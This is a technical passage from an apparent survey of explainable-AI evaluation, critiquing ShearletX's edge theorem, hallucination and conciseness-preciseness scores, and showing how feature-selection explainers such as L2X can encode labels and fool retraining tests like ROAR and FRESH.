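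WaveletX uses the same objective as ShearletX, but with wavelets instead of shearlets. Its pictures lack the ambiguous blur of CartoonX, which indicates that the spatial penalty removes it. ShearletX draws edges more crisply than WaveletX because a long edge takes fewer shearlets than wavelets. It is also slower, taking 54 seconds per image in one test, compared with 8 for WaveletX and 12 for a smooth pixel mask.

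Like the information bottleneck method IBA, ShearletX and WaveletX use objectives that reward a higher class probability, so they can make the network more confident than it was about the original photograph.

### The theorem that masking adds no edges

Kolek and colleagues define an explanation artefact as an edge that appears in the explanation but not in the image. They set out to prove that ShearletX cannot create such edges, at least in an idealised image with unlimited resolution.

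The proof needs an exact definition of an edge. We cut out a small patch around a point in the image, using a window that fades smoothly to zero, and decompose the patch into waves. The image is smooth at that point in a given direction if the amplitudes of the waves in and around that direction shrink faster than any inverse power of their frequency. The wavefront set, WF(x), is the set of all point-direction pairs where this fails. For an image made of smooth regions with sharp boundaries, these pairs give exactly the locations and orientations of the edges.

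The theorem concerns an image x and the result x̂ of masking its shearlet coefficients:

WF(x̂) ⊆ WF(x)

Every edge in the explanation is therefore at a place, and in a direction, where the image already had one. The proof relies on a known property of shearlets. Wherever the image is smooth, its coefficients shrink faster than any power of the scale a as a approaches zero, and wherever it has an edge they do not. A mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so

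|SH(x̂)| = m |SH(x)| ≤ |SH(x)|

Coefficients that shrink quickly before masking still shrink quickly afterwards, because masking multiplies them by numbers no greater than 1. A new edge would require coefficients that shrink more slowly, so masking cannot create one.

This argument has a gap, because the equality does not hold in general. Kolek and colleagues infer it from the invertibility of the shearlet transform, but their transform is also highly redundant, with 49 coefficients per pixel in each colour. Suppose a transform stores a number z twice, as (z, z), and recovers it by averaging. Masking the second copy gives (z, 0), which averages to z/2. Transforming z/2 then gives (z/2, z/2), not (z, 0). The theorem is probably still true, since fine shearlets at different places or angles barely overlap and so have little effect on one another's coefficients. A complete proof would have to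 show that this effect is small enough.

The corresponding theorem for WaveletX avoids the gap by assuming an orthonormal basis, where no coefficient duplicates any part of another. It instead defines edges as points where the image is not smooth enough, and again uses the rate at which fine coefficients shrink. However, the theorem as stated requires only that each wavelet covers a limited area, which is too weak because it admits the Haar wavelet. Consider four pixels that brighten evenly, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the two finest Haar coefficients leaves 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, with a jump in the middle twice as large as any step in the original. At unlimited resolution, the same masking turns a smooth gradient into a staircase. The theorem needs smooth wavelets. CartoonX used a smoother kind than Haar, so the flaw is in the theorem's statement more than in the method.

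### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns detail at ever finer scales, but real photographs have no detail finer than a pixel. A single shearlet is smooth, so it has no edge in the theorem's sense, but a fine one looks like a thin stripe on a screen. Near a real edge, many such stripes combine to form a clean boundary, and removing some can leave others visible. The theorem also allows edges wherever the image already has them, which in a photograph of grass or leaves is almost everywhere. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how many artificial edges appear in practice.

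An explanation can form a new shape from edges already in the image. Kolek and colleagues applied CartoonX to a photograph of a man holding a dog, which a network had labelled "diaper". In the explanation, the man appears to be holding a baby. The network also labelled a photograph of a dog on a leopard-patterned armchair "Egyptian cat". CartoonX joined the dog's head to parts of the armchair, which became the body and legs of a cat.

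Kolek and colleagues use these pictures to suggest why the network made its errors. For instance, it may have associated diapers with babies, and babies with the way the man holds the dog. That may well be right, and revealing such a confusion is valuable. But CartoonX searches for a simplified picture that keeps the "Egyptian cat" score, and it can do so by assembling a cat from parts of the photograph. It could therefore produce the same picture whether the network had combined the dog and the armchair in the original photograph or responded to something else there. Replacing the armchair with a plain one, and changing nothing else, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the network still classified the photograph as "Egyptian cat", the explanation based on the dog and the armchair would be hard to defend.

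During optimisation, the classifier also responds to noisy images, while the reader sees only SH⁻¹(m ⊙ SH(x)), with zeros where the noise was. The theorem covers the reader's picture but not the noisy images, which can contain new edges from the noise itself. Kolek and colleagues average over 16 noise samples, so the chance patterns in any one sample are unlikely to matter. But the mask still determines where the noise goes, and a patch of rough texture with a definite outline could itself act as evidence for a class. That outline might be faint or absent in the picture the reader sees.

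CartoonX widens the difference by displaying its explanation in greyscale, although the search used the colour image. A simple precaution with either method is to run the classifier on the displayed picture as well. The displayed picture is also an unnatural image, so a high score is not conclusive, but a low score means that the picture alone is not enough for the classification.

### Counting artificial edges

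Kolek and colleagues measure how often artificial edges occur with what they call the hallucination score:

HS = #(Edges(explanation) \ Edges(image)) / #Edges(image)

An edge detector marks the edge pixels in both the image and the explanation. The score is the number of pixels marked in the explanation but not in the image, divided by the total number marked in the image. If a photograph has 4,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 1,000, of which 200 are not marked in the photograph, the score is 200/4,000 = 0.05. In the barn example, an explanation with a score of around 0.01 had very few visible artificial edges.

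The score needs no access to the classifier and is easy to compute, but several things can distort it:

- It depends on how busy the photograph is. The same 200 new edge pixels score 0.05 in a photograph with 4,000 edge pixels and 0.5 in one with 400, so a detailed background can hide a substantial invented shape.
- Every edge counts equally, including edges that make no difference to the classifier.
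- An edge that moves by one pixel counts as new if one applies the formula literally.
- The detector itself uses shearlets. Kolek and colleagues chose it because it found edges more reliably than the standard Canny detector, but a detector unrelated to ShearletX would have made a more independent test.

The score also cannot detect a new shape made from edges already in the original image. If the "Egyptian cat" consists entirely of edges from the dog and the armchair, its hallucination score is 0. A completely black explanation also scores 0, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of whether the explanation preserves the output.

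### Scoring size and accuracy together

For that purpose, Kolek and colleagues introduce the conciseness-preciseness (CP) score:

CP = retained class probability / retained image information

The score's numerator is the class probability for the explanation divided by the class probability for the original image. Its denominator is the information in the explanation divided by the information in the original. A high score is supposed to mean that a small amount of information preserves most of the output.

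They measure information in three ways. One adds up the absolute values of the pixels. Another does the same for the coefficients that the method masks, which may be pixels, wavelets or shearlets. The version closest to information theory uses entropy. It squares each coefficient cᵢ, scales the squares so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy H of the result as if these were probabilities. With mask weights mᵢ, the retained information is

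exp(H{|mᵢcᵢ|²}) / exp(H{|cᵢ|²})

The exponential of the entropy, measured in nats, gives an effective number of coefficients. Four equal coefficients have an entropy of ln 4, so their effective number is 4. If only one of them is kept, the entropy is 0 and the effective number is 1, so the retained information is 1/4.

When the coefficients are unequal, removing part of the image can increase the measure. Suppose the four squared coefficients are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an effective number of 2.56. Removing the largest leaves three equal coefficients, with an effective number of 3. The "retained information" is then 117%, even though the mask has removed the dominant part of the image. A mask that instead multiplied every coefficient by 0.01 would make the image almost black but leave the measure at 100%, because scaling does not change the proportions.

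Like the entropy of Zorro's masks, the entropy in the CP score measures only how evenly something is spread, here the image's energy over its coefficients. It is not a conditional entropy. Only the numerator of the CP score involves the classifier.

### The comparison on 500 photographs

Kolek and colleagues computed both scores for 500 random ImageNet photographs, using ResNet18, a relatively small image network. They compared ShearletX, WaveletX, smooth masks covering 20% of the image, and pixel masks with no smoothness constraint.

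Smooth masks had hallucination scores very close to zero, while unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high scores. ShearletX and WaveletX had moderately higher averages than smooth masks, but their worst cases were far better than those of pixel masks. This supports the view that masking shearlets or wavelets largely prevents artificial edges in real photographs, despite the gaps in the theorems.

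ShearletX beat both WaveletX and smooth masks on all three versions of the CP score. It still beat smooth masks when they covered 5% or 10% of the image, and on a second network, MobileNetV3-Small. Varying the area matters because the user fixes it in advance, and it largely determines how concise a smooth mask can be. But ShearletX's objective rewards a high class probability and penalises both the size of the mask and the sum of the pixel values, so it comes close to optimising two of the three versions directly, whereas smooth masks are not optimised to darken the pixels they keep.

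The unconstrained pixel masks got the highest entropy-based CP score. Kolek and colleagues disqualify them because of their hallucination scores, and say that a higher CP score is better only if the explanation has no artefacts. An artificial barn can give the classifier strong evidence with few pixels, which raises the score's numerator and lowers its denominator. Ranking by CP score alone would therefore put the most misleading explanation first, which is a useful warning about information scores in general.

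Kolek and colleagues also ran a test less closely tied to ShearletX's own objective. For 50 photographs, they ranked pixels by magnitude in the ShearletX explanation and restored the original pixels in that order. On two of three networks, this ranking raised the class probability more effectively than Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM did. When they deleted pixels in the same order, replacing them with blurred values, ShearletX was competitive but not best. Both tests use the photograph's own pixel values instead of the masked picture, so the results suggest that ShearletX often finds the right places, but they do not show that the network used the shapes ShearletX displays there.

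The CP score divides the retained class probability by the retained information, which causes a further problem even when there are no artefacts. Suppose one explanation retains 0.30 of the class probability with 2% of the information, and another retains 0.95 with 10%. The first scores 0.30/0.02 = 15 and the second 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, so the CP score ranks the first higher although it has lost most of the output it was meant to explain. A nearly blank image that retained 0.001 of the class probability with 0.001% of the information would score 100.

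The three-feature model shows how this can hide a control feature. Suppose the input is (1, 0, 1), fair coin tosses replace the removed bits, and information is measured by the share of features kept. The selection {a, c} preserves the output exactly with two thirds of the features, so it scores 1.5. Keeping only {a} lowers the average output from 0.9 to 0.7, which retains 0.78 of the probability with one third of the features and scores 2.33. Keeping only {c} lowers the average output to 0.5 and scores 1.67. The ratio therefore ranks {a, c}, the only small selection that fully preserves the output, below two selections that do not.

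Reporting the two quantities separately avoids this. An auditor could require an explanation to retain, say, 90% of the class probability, and compare sizes only among the explanations that do. RDE's tolerance works this way. The 0.30 explanation would then fail, however small it was. The auditor would still have to choose the threshold, but readers could see that choice and disagree with it, whereas a ratio fixes the trade-off between size and accuracy without anyone having to defend it.

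## Labels given away by the choice of features

An explanation made up only of real input features can still mislead, because the choice of features can itself reveal the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* showed this in 2021 with L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together. On MNIST, L2X selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor identified the handwritten digit with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a model that received all 784 pixels. Puli and colleagues describe the selected pixel as a black background pixel, so its value reveals almost nothing about the digit.

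The selector receives the whole image, so it can work out the digit and then signal the answer by position. For example, it might select the top left pixel for every 0, the pixel beside it for every 1, and so on. The predictor learns which position goes with which digit and has no use for the pixel's value. Specifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits, and a choice among 784 positions can carry 9.6. (The predictor does have to distinguish a selected pixel from a removed one, so this code fails if both have a value of exactly zero.)

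Training the selector and predictor jointly rewards selections that encode the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features uses at most one feature per input. If the input leaves some uncertainty about the label, the selector can encode class probabilities instead, with each mask standing for a different set of probabilities.

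L2X and INVASE each train a selector and a predictor together, so the selector can encode the label in its choice of pixels. A predictor that has never seen this code can't use it. When a second predictor, trained on random subsets of pixels, received L2X's selections, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. With INVASE's selections, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

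### REAL-X

The remedy in *Have We Learned to Explain?* is a method called REAL-X, which trains the predictor without reference to the selector. For each training example, a coin toss determines whether to keep each feature, and the predictor learns to predict the label from whatever remains. The tosses have nothing to do with the input, so the pattern of kept features carries no information about the label. The selector then looks for the selection S that maximises

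E[log q(y | x_S)] − λ|S|

where q is this predictor and λ is the penalty for each feature.

On MNIST, REAL-X reached an accuracy of 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the independent one. A control method that used the same optimiser but trained its predictor jointly fell from 92.8% with its own predictor to 56.9% with the independent one. REAL-X's smaller drop therefore seems to come from training the predictor separately.

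REAL-X also did better at finding control features, which determine which other features matter. In three artificial datasets with one such feature, it selected that feature for every input, while L2X, INVASE and the control method did so for 24% to 62% of inputs. However, REAL-X selected irrelevant features more often than INVASE (up to 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1%). Its predictor also has a harder task because it has to handle any subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with every feature added.

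In a test on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% when measured with the independent predictor. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29. The rankings are evidence of plausibility, but the fall in accuracy is better evidence that L2X was signalling the label through its selections.

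### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues turned the problem into a definition that applies to any method of selecting features. Let E_v be 1 if the method selects the set of features v, and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, for explanations that occur with positive probability, Y depends on E_v even when the selected values x_v are known. In that case

p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v)

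The right-hand side is the best prediction from the values alone. The left-hand side also uses the fact that the method chose these features.

A method encodes only if the selected values leave some doubt about whether it would select those features, and resolving that doubt helps to predict the label. A method that chose between two features by tossing a coin would meet the first condition but not the second, because the toss is unrelated to the label.

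A method that selects the same features for every input can't encode the label in its selection. If a hospital's method shows blood pressure and age for every patient, E_v is always 1, and a doctor learns nothing from the fact that the method chose these features. Any predictive power the explanation has must come from the values shown. The explanation may still be bad, since blood pressure and age may be poor predictors of the diagnosis.

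Puli and colleagues show that the definition covers three kinds of encoding that earlier work had described informally. In position-based encoding, the location of the selected feature signals the label, as with the MNIST pixels. In their medical example, a method shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is likely. Neither feature helps with the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer the diagnosis from which one is shown.

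Prediction-based encoding selects a feature that, on its own, points to the answer the method has already worked out from the whole input. Suppose a dataset contains four equally common reviews:

- My day was terrible, but the movie was good.
- My day was terrible, but the movie was not great.
- The movie was terrible, but the day was not great.
- The movie was not great, but the day was not great.

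"Terrible" is the most negative word available, so the method selects it whenever it appears in a review that is negative about the film. In the first review, it selects "good" instead. "Terrible" is the fourth word in three reviews, two of which are negative about the film, so the word alone gives a probability of 2/3 that the review is negative. The method selects it only in those two, so knowing that it was selected raises the probability to 1. In the second review, the selected word does not describe the film.

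Marginal encoding occurs when a method uses a control feature to choose what to show but doesn't show that feature. For the chest pain patients described earlier, such a method would show the cardiac imaging or the chest X-ray but not the troponin level that determined the choice, so a doctor would see the right image without knowing why it was relevant.

### Encoding in the three-feature model

The three-feature model gives the simplest case of marginal encoding. Suppose a method selects a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Given only that a = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.7, as in the L2X example. But the method selects a only when c = 1, so knowing that it selected a raises the probability to 0.9. This reduces the uncertainty about Y from 0.881 bits to 0.469 bits, as low as knowing all three features would make it.

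The missing control feature also makes the explanations hard to follow. If c changes from 1 to 0 while a stays at 1 and b at 0, the explanation changes from "a = 1" to "b = 0" and the likely label from 1 to 0. Someone who saw only a and b could not tell why either changed.

Adding c to the selection solves this. If the method selects {a, c} when c = 1 and {b, c} when c = 0, the displayed value of c determines which set it selects, so knowing the selection gives no information beyond the displayed values.

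### RDE can encode too

Encoding can also occur without a learned selector. L2X encodes through a predictor that learns the selector's code, whereas RDE has no second network and optimises each input separately. Puli and colleagues do not apply their definition of encoding to RDE, but the following calculation shows that RDE can meet it.

With fair coin tosses as the filling, the distortion of each small selection depends only on whether a and b are equal:

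| Selection | Distortion if a = b | Distortion if a ≠ b |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| the feature that c points to | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| the other of a and b | 0.08 | 0.24 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the empty selection fails, so the smallest acceptable selection has one feature. If a and b differ, only the feature c points to is acceptable. If a and b are equal, they tie. When ties are broken in favour of the feature c points to, RDE selects a whenever c = 1 and b whenever c = 0, as the encoding method above does.

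The result doesn't depend on how RDE breaks ties. Of the four inputs with a = 1, (1, 0, 0) has an output of 0.1 and the other three have 0.9. On (1, 0, 0), {a} has a distortion of 0.24, which exceeds the tolerance. So whenever RDE selects {a} on an input with a = 1, the probability of Y = 1 is 0.9, while knowing only that a = 1 gives 0.7.

Encoding disappears in this model if the tolerance is below 0.08, because RDE then has to find a selection with zero distortion. The values in such a selection fully determine the output, so the choice of features adds no information about it. The version of RDE with a penalty λ for each feature also avoids encoding here. As shown earlier, it returns either a selection with zero distortion or, at a higher λ, the empty selection, which is the same for every input. For photographs or long texts, however, a small selection with zero distortion will rarely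 exist, so in practice users have to accept some distortion and the possibility of encoding.

REAL-X can encode for the same reason. Its predictor does not use the pattern of selected features, but its selector still receives the whole input, including c. At (1, 0, 1), the best single feature is again a, so a selector limited to one feature chooses a, and must use c to do so. Without that limit, the same happens at the penalties for which the INVASE objective selects {a}.

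Experiments by Puli and colleagues support this. They ran REAL-X with a limit of one feature on artificial data with the same structure as the three-feature model, plus two irrelevant features. Its selections matched the marginal encoding on at least 80% of inputs. They also built images from four patches, in which a colour on the left determined whether the upper or lower animal picture on the right decided the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the picture that decided the label in every image and never selected the colour. So although training the predictor on random subsets stops it from using a code, a tight limit on size can still produce explanations that encode.

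### Explaining one chosen class

Many methods explain a model's output by scoring each feature for one chosen class, and the scores change if a different class is chosen. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls these methods class-dependent and includes LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients among them. They give low scores to features that count against the chosen class, so an explanation made of the top-scoring features can leave out the contrary evidence.

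Their example is a hospital discharge note containing the words "pt denies chest pain". Given the full note, the probability of readmission might be 55%. An explanation of the class "readmitted" could omit "denies" because the word lowers that probability, and the probability given the remaining text might be 80%.

If the user asks for an explanation of the true label, the selected features can predict that label better than the whole input does. The three-feature model shows how. Suppose a method keeps the two features that make the observed label most probable. At (1, 0, 1), Y is 1 nine times in ten, and the method keeps a and c, which give Y = 1 a probability of 0.9. When Y is 0, the method drops a, and this raises the probability of Y = 0 from 0.1 to 0.5. The average log loss is

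0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.237 bits

Every other input gives the same result by symmetry. Y has 1 bit of uncertainty. Two features appear to remove 0.763 bits of it, but all three together remove only 0.531, leaving 0.469. The extra information came from the label, which the method used to decide what to hide. In encoding, by contrast, the selection depends only on the input.

One precaution is to explain the predicted class instead. The prediction is a function of the input, and Jethani and colleagues prove that a selection based only on the input can't beat the whole input on average. Such a selection can still make the predicted class look too likely for a particular input. They describe a clinician starting a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model puts the risk of death at 52%, but highlights chosen to support "death" would leave out passages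 that count against that prediction and could change the patient's care. The same objection applies to IBA and ShearletX, because their objectives reward a higher probability for one class.

Jethani and colleagues recommend "distribution-aware" methods, which are designed to preserve the probabilities of all the classes. They introduce two, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which score features by how much removing them changes the whole distribution. A word such as "denies" would then count as important because removing it changes the prediction, whichever class it favours. RDE's distortion has a similar advantage, since it penalises a rise in the class score as much as a fall. But being distribution-aware does not prevent encoding, since REAL-X is distribution-aware and still left out the control feature when it could select only one feature.

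### Codes in saliency maps and concepts

A saliency map scores every feature instead of selecting some, but the order of the scores can also encode the label. Suppose two pixels are irrelevant to a model. If a method always ranks the left one higher for cats and the right one higher for dogs, the ranking reveals the class even though the pixels' values do not. Keeping only the top-scoring pixels turns this ranking into an encoding selection.

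Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, looked for such codes in 12 common methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP. They used small logical tasks made of AND, OR and XOR gates, in which some features had no effect on the answer. Each task had between 256 and 65,536 possible inputs, so they could list them all and work out which features could justify each answer. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on the tasks, masked the features with low saliency scores, and trained new networks on what remained. They concluded that saliency methods can encode information about the class in the order of their scores.

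The logical tasks avoid a difficulty with photographs, where neighbouring pixels share so much information that nobody can tell which ones the model needed. The result does not show how often the choice of features gives away the label in larger models. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that a flaw in simple relations can also appear in complex ones. This is a reasonable warning, but they do not estimate how large the flaw would be.

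Attention weights can also encode. Puli and colleagues built a small attention model for data with a control feature. The highest attention weight goes to one feature when the control feature is on and to another when it is off, but never to the control feature. The model predicts the label as well as possible, so the encoding does not result from poor training.

A related problem affects concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "has wings", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. The predicted concepts are meant to explain the label, but each prediction is usually a probability, and its exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept.

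Suppose c is the only concept in the three-feature model. A model could encode c = 1 as 0.99 when the output is high and 0.98 when it is low, and c = 0 as 0.02 when the output is high and 0.01 when it is low. Each value rounds to the correct c, but the second decimal place reveals whether the output is high or low.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the leakage as

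I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the true concepts and ĉ is the predicted ones. This is the extra information about the label that the predicted concepts carry once the true ones are known. In the example, c alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, and adding ĉ reduces it to 0.469 bits, so the leakage is 0.531 bits. Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 would remove the leakage here, though Makonnen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that some can remain even with rounded concepts.

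To estimate the leakage, they trained one classifier to predict the label from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ, then subtracted the second classifier's log loss from the first's. They tested this on artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, between 500 and 10,000 observations, and 50 or 200 concepts. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell with the built-in leakage, most reliably when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees.

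These tests checked whether the estimate moved in the right direction, but not whether it gave the right number of bits. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The estimate is the difference between two classifiers' expected log losses. Each loss can only overestimate the entropy it stands for, but their difference can be too high or too low. A small positive estimate is therefore weak evidence of leakage, and an estimate of zero doesn't prove that there is none.

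### Hiding which features are missing

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) show in *Hide&Seek* that jointly trained selectors can omit important features in more situations than the 2021 proofs covered. Their result concerns what they call switch features, which affect the label only through the range their value falls in. In their example, temperature is the switch feature, and a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when it is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer.

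Temperature is important every day, so a faithful selector should always include it. But a selector could drop it on warm days, and the predictor could learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. The predictions stay exactly as good and the explanations for warm days become one feature shorter, so this solution scores better on the training objective. The earlier proof about control features required each branch to use a distinct set of features. Here the signal is the absence of the switch feature, temperature, so the branches can share some or all of their other features, and the label can be a number instead of a class.

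The selector can omit the switch feature for any one part of its range, so the theorem guarantees a better-scoring solution that omits it at least as often as the feature falls in its most common part. If the temperature is equally likely to be above or below 20°C, that is half the time. Training may not find this solution, but in tests with a switch feature that was equally likely to be positive or negative, INVASE selected the feature for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. Ellinson and colleagues calculated that if INVASE had always selected the switch feature, the share of relevant features it found would have risen from 83–90% to at least 99.8%. This omission therefore explains nearly all the features it missed.

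Their method, also called Hide&Seek, prevents the predictor from detecting which features are missing. It replaces each removed feature with a random draw from that feature's distribution instead of setting it to zero, so a removed temperature looks like any other temperature. The method blends each original value with its replacement, as the gradient-descent version of RDE does, and trains the selector and predictor together while gradually increasing the penalty on the mask.

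In the tests with a switch feature, the median run of Hide&Seek identified that feature for every input. REAL-X did equally well but took 76 seconds to train and explain the data, compared with 5 seconds for Hide&Seek and well over an hour for INVASE.

Replacing some of an input's features can change the distribution of inputs, even when the replacements follow the correct distribution given the kept features. The distribution stays the same if the selection is fixed in advance, but a selector chooses features after seeing their values. Suppose it keeps a fair bit when the bit is 1 and replaces it with a coin toss when it is 0. The altered bit is then 1 three quarters of the time instead of half. Ellinson and colleagues claim that leakage is impossible in an ideal version of Hide&Seek that replaces features this way, but their argument relies on the altered inputs having the same distribution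 as real ones.

Even with random replacement, a selector could encode the label in its choice of irrelevant features. Given 100 irrelevant fair bits, it could keep the ones and replace the zeros with random bits if the label is 1, and do the reverse if the label is 0. The predictor would receive about 75 ones when the label is 1 and about 25 when it is 0, so it could identify the label by counting. This code keeps about 50 features, so a penalty on the number of selected features would normally discourage it. Leakage therefore remains possible under random replacement but requires selecting many features, which is consistent with the good test results.

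Another problem with the blended mask is that Hide&Seek treats a feature as selected only if its weight is above 0.5, so a feature with a weight of 0.4 counts as unselected even though 40% of its value reached the predictor.

Correlated features are a harder test, because replacing features independently can produce unusual combinations that reveal that a feature was removed. When Ellinson and colleagues set the correlation between every pair of features as high as 0.9, Hide&Seek still identified the switch feature for more than 99.4% of inputs on average. It did less well on records of 30,000 credit card customers, where they generated artificial labels from real, highly correlated features and used age as the switch. Hide&Seek had the best overall scores of the three methods they tried, but between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. On one set of labels with no switch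 feature, it found only 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them.

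## Scoring an explanation with conditional entropy

A score for explanations should reward selected feature values that predict the model's output, but not information about the output that comes from which features were selected. Conditional entropy meets both requirements if a method selects the same features for every input. Most methods select different features for different inputs, and the available scores handle this in different ways.

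In this section, Y is a label drawn from the model's output probabilities. Entropies are in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats) because the papers on these scores use natural logarithms.

### Fixed and varying selections

A predictor q that gives the actual label a probability of q(y | x_S) incurs a log loss of −log q(y | x_S). As in the derivation of L2X's bound, the expected loss for a fixed set of features S splits into two parts:

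E[−log q(Y | X_S)] = H(Y | X_S) + E[KL(p(Y | X_S) ‖ q(Y | X_S))]

The second part is zero if q gives the true probabilities, so the lowest possible expected loss is the conditional entropy H(Y | X_S). In the three-feature model, a predictor given only a has an expected loss of 0.611 nats, which is H(Y | a), if it uses the correct probability of 0.7, and 0.765 nats if it uses 0.9.

The encoding selection from the last section shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. A predictor that doesn't use this rule gives the displayed value a probability of 0.7, and its loss is 0.441. A predictor that uses the rule gives it 0.9, and its loss is 0.325, the same as with the whole input. Both losses are below 0.611, the lowest conditional entropy for any fixed single feature. Even the first predictor benefits from the selection, because the method shows a only when c = 1, and Y then equals a 90% of the time.

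The two losses are related in general. Let v be the set that the method selects for an input, and let E_v be 1 whenever it selects v, as before. Then

loss from the values alone = loss from the values and the choice + E[KL(p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ‖ p(y | x_v))]

The last term is 0.116 here. It is zero exactly when a method does not encode, so the gap between the two losses measures encoding.

### Removing the selected features and retraining

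The best-known retraining test removes the selected features and examines the rest. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They scored every pixel of every training and test image with an explanation method, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the method has found pixels that matter.

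Retraining separates the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information remained. They also built a dataset with 16 features, 4 of them informative, and removed the uninformative ones first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which would have made that ranking look good, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to be removed.

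On three large image datasets, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better under ROAR than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the method explained. It can learn to use features that the original ignored, such as a patient's weight in pounds after the test removes the weight in kilograms. ROAR may therefore show no effect until every redundant copy is removed.

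Puli and colleagues proved that ROAR can also give an encoding explanation its best possible score. Suppose the encoding selection removes a when c = 1, leaving b and c, and removes b when c = 0, leaving a and c. In each case, the remaining a or b is irrelevant to Y on those inputs. The remaining features therefore carry no information about Y, so the explanation counts as complete under ROAR even though it never included c.

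### Keeping only the selected features

Puli and colleagues say the same of FRESH, which they describe as another test that predicts the label from the features an explanation leaves out. This does not match the original definition in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020), where a first model supplies importance scores, an extractor uses them to select words, and a separate classifier trains and makes predictions on the selected words only. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) uses FRESH in this way to score explanations, giving an explanation a better score when the classifier performs better.

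The conclusion about encoding survives the correction, though it needs a different argument. Given the encoding selection, a classifier trained on the selected bit learns that Y equals it nine times out of ten. Its loss is 0.325, the same as with the whole input, so the explanation again gets the best possible score. The table shows both tests on the three-feature model, using log loss in place of accuracy:

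| Selection | Loss without the selected features (ROAR, higher is better) | Loss with only the selected features (FRESH, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 (encodes) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| always a | 0.509 | 0.611 |
| always c | 0.509 | 0.693 |

Neither test can distinguish between the first two rows. In both tests, the classifier trains on the method's own selections, so it can learn the method's rule.

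Jain and colleagues designed FRESH mainly to build a classifier, and they claim only that the selected words faithfully explain that final classifier. They explicitly allow the first model's scores to be unfaithful. Using FRESH to judge explanations of an existing model therefore shows how informative the selected words are, but not whether the model used them. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, for example, words chosen by the DeepLift method gave an F1 score of 97.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.9 for the full texts. Part of a text can't contain more information about the label than the whole, so a difference like this reflects how training went.

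### Information in the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how much of a retraining score can come from the shape of the mask. Let M be the mask and X′ the altered input. The chain rule for mutual information gives two expressions for the information that X′ and M together carry about Y, and setting them equal yields

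I(X′;Y) = I(X′;Y | M) + I(M;Y) − I(M;Y | X′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the feature information, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the mask information, and the third, called the mitigator, offsets it. If the removed pixels all have a reserved value such as pure black, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the altered image. The mitigator is then zero, so it offsets none of the mask information.

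This can make a good explanation look bad. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right side of a picture, and a sensible method marks the object's pixels. ROAR removes them, but the hole shows where the object was, so the retrained classifier is still accurate and the explanation fails the test. In a test like FRESH, which rewards accuracy, the same leak would raise an explanation's score.

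Rong and colleagues recommend filling the gaps so that the mask is hard to infer. Their version, ROAD ("remove and debias"), also skips retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Its rankings of methods were much more consistent between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in both ROAR and ROAD related to how blurred an importance map is.

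Mask information alone also fails to detect the encoding in the three-feature model. The encoding selection's mask reveals c, but c is independent of Y, so I(M;Y) is zero. The mask is informative about Y only in combination with the value of the selected bit, so the decomposition counts all 0.368 nats from the bit and mask together as feature information. Mask information can detect position codes such as L2X's on MNIST, but detecting a hidden control feature requires a measure that holds the selected values fixed.

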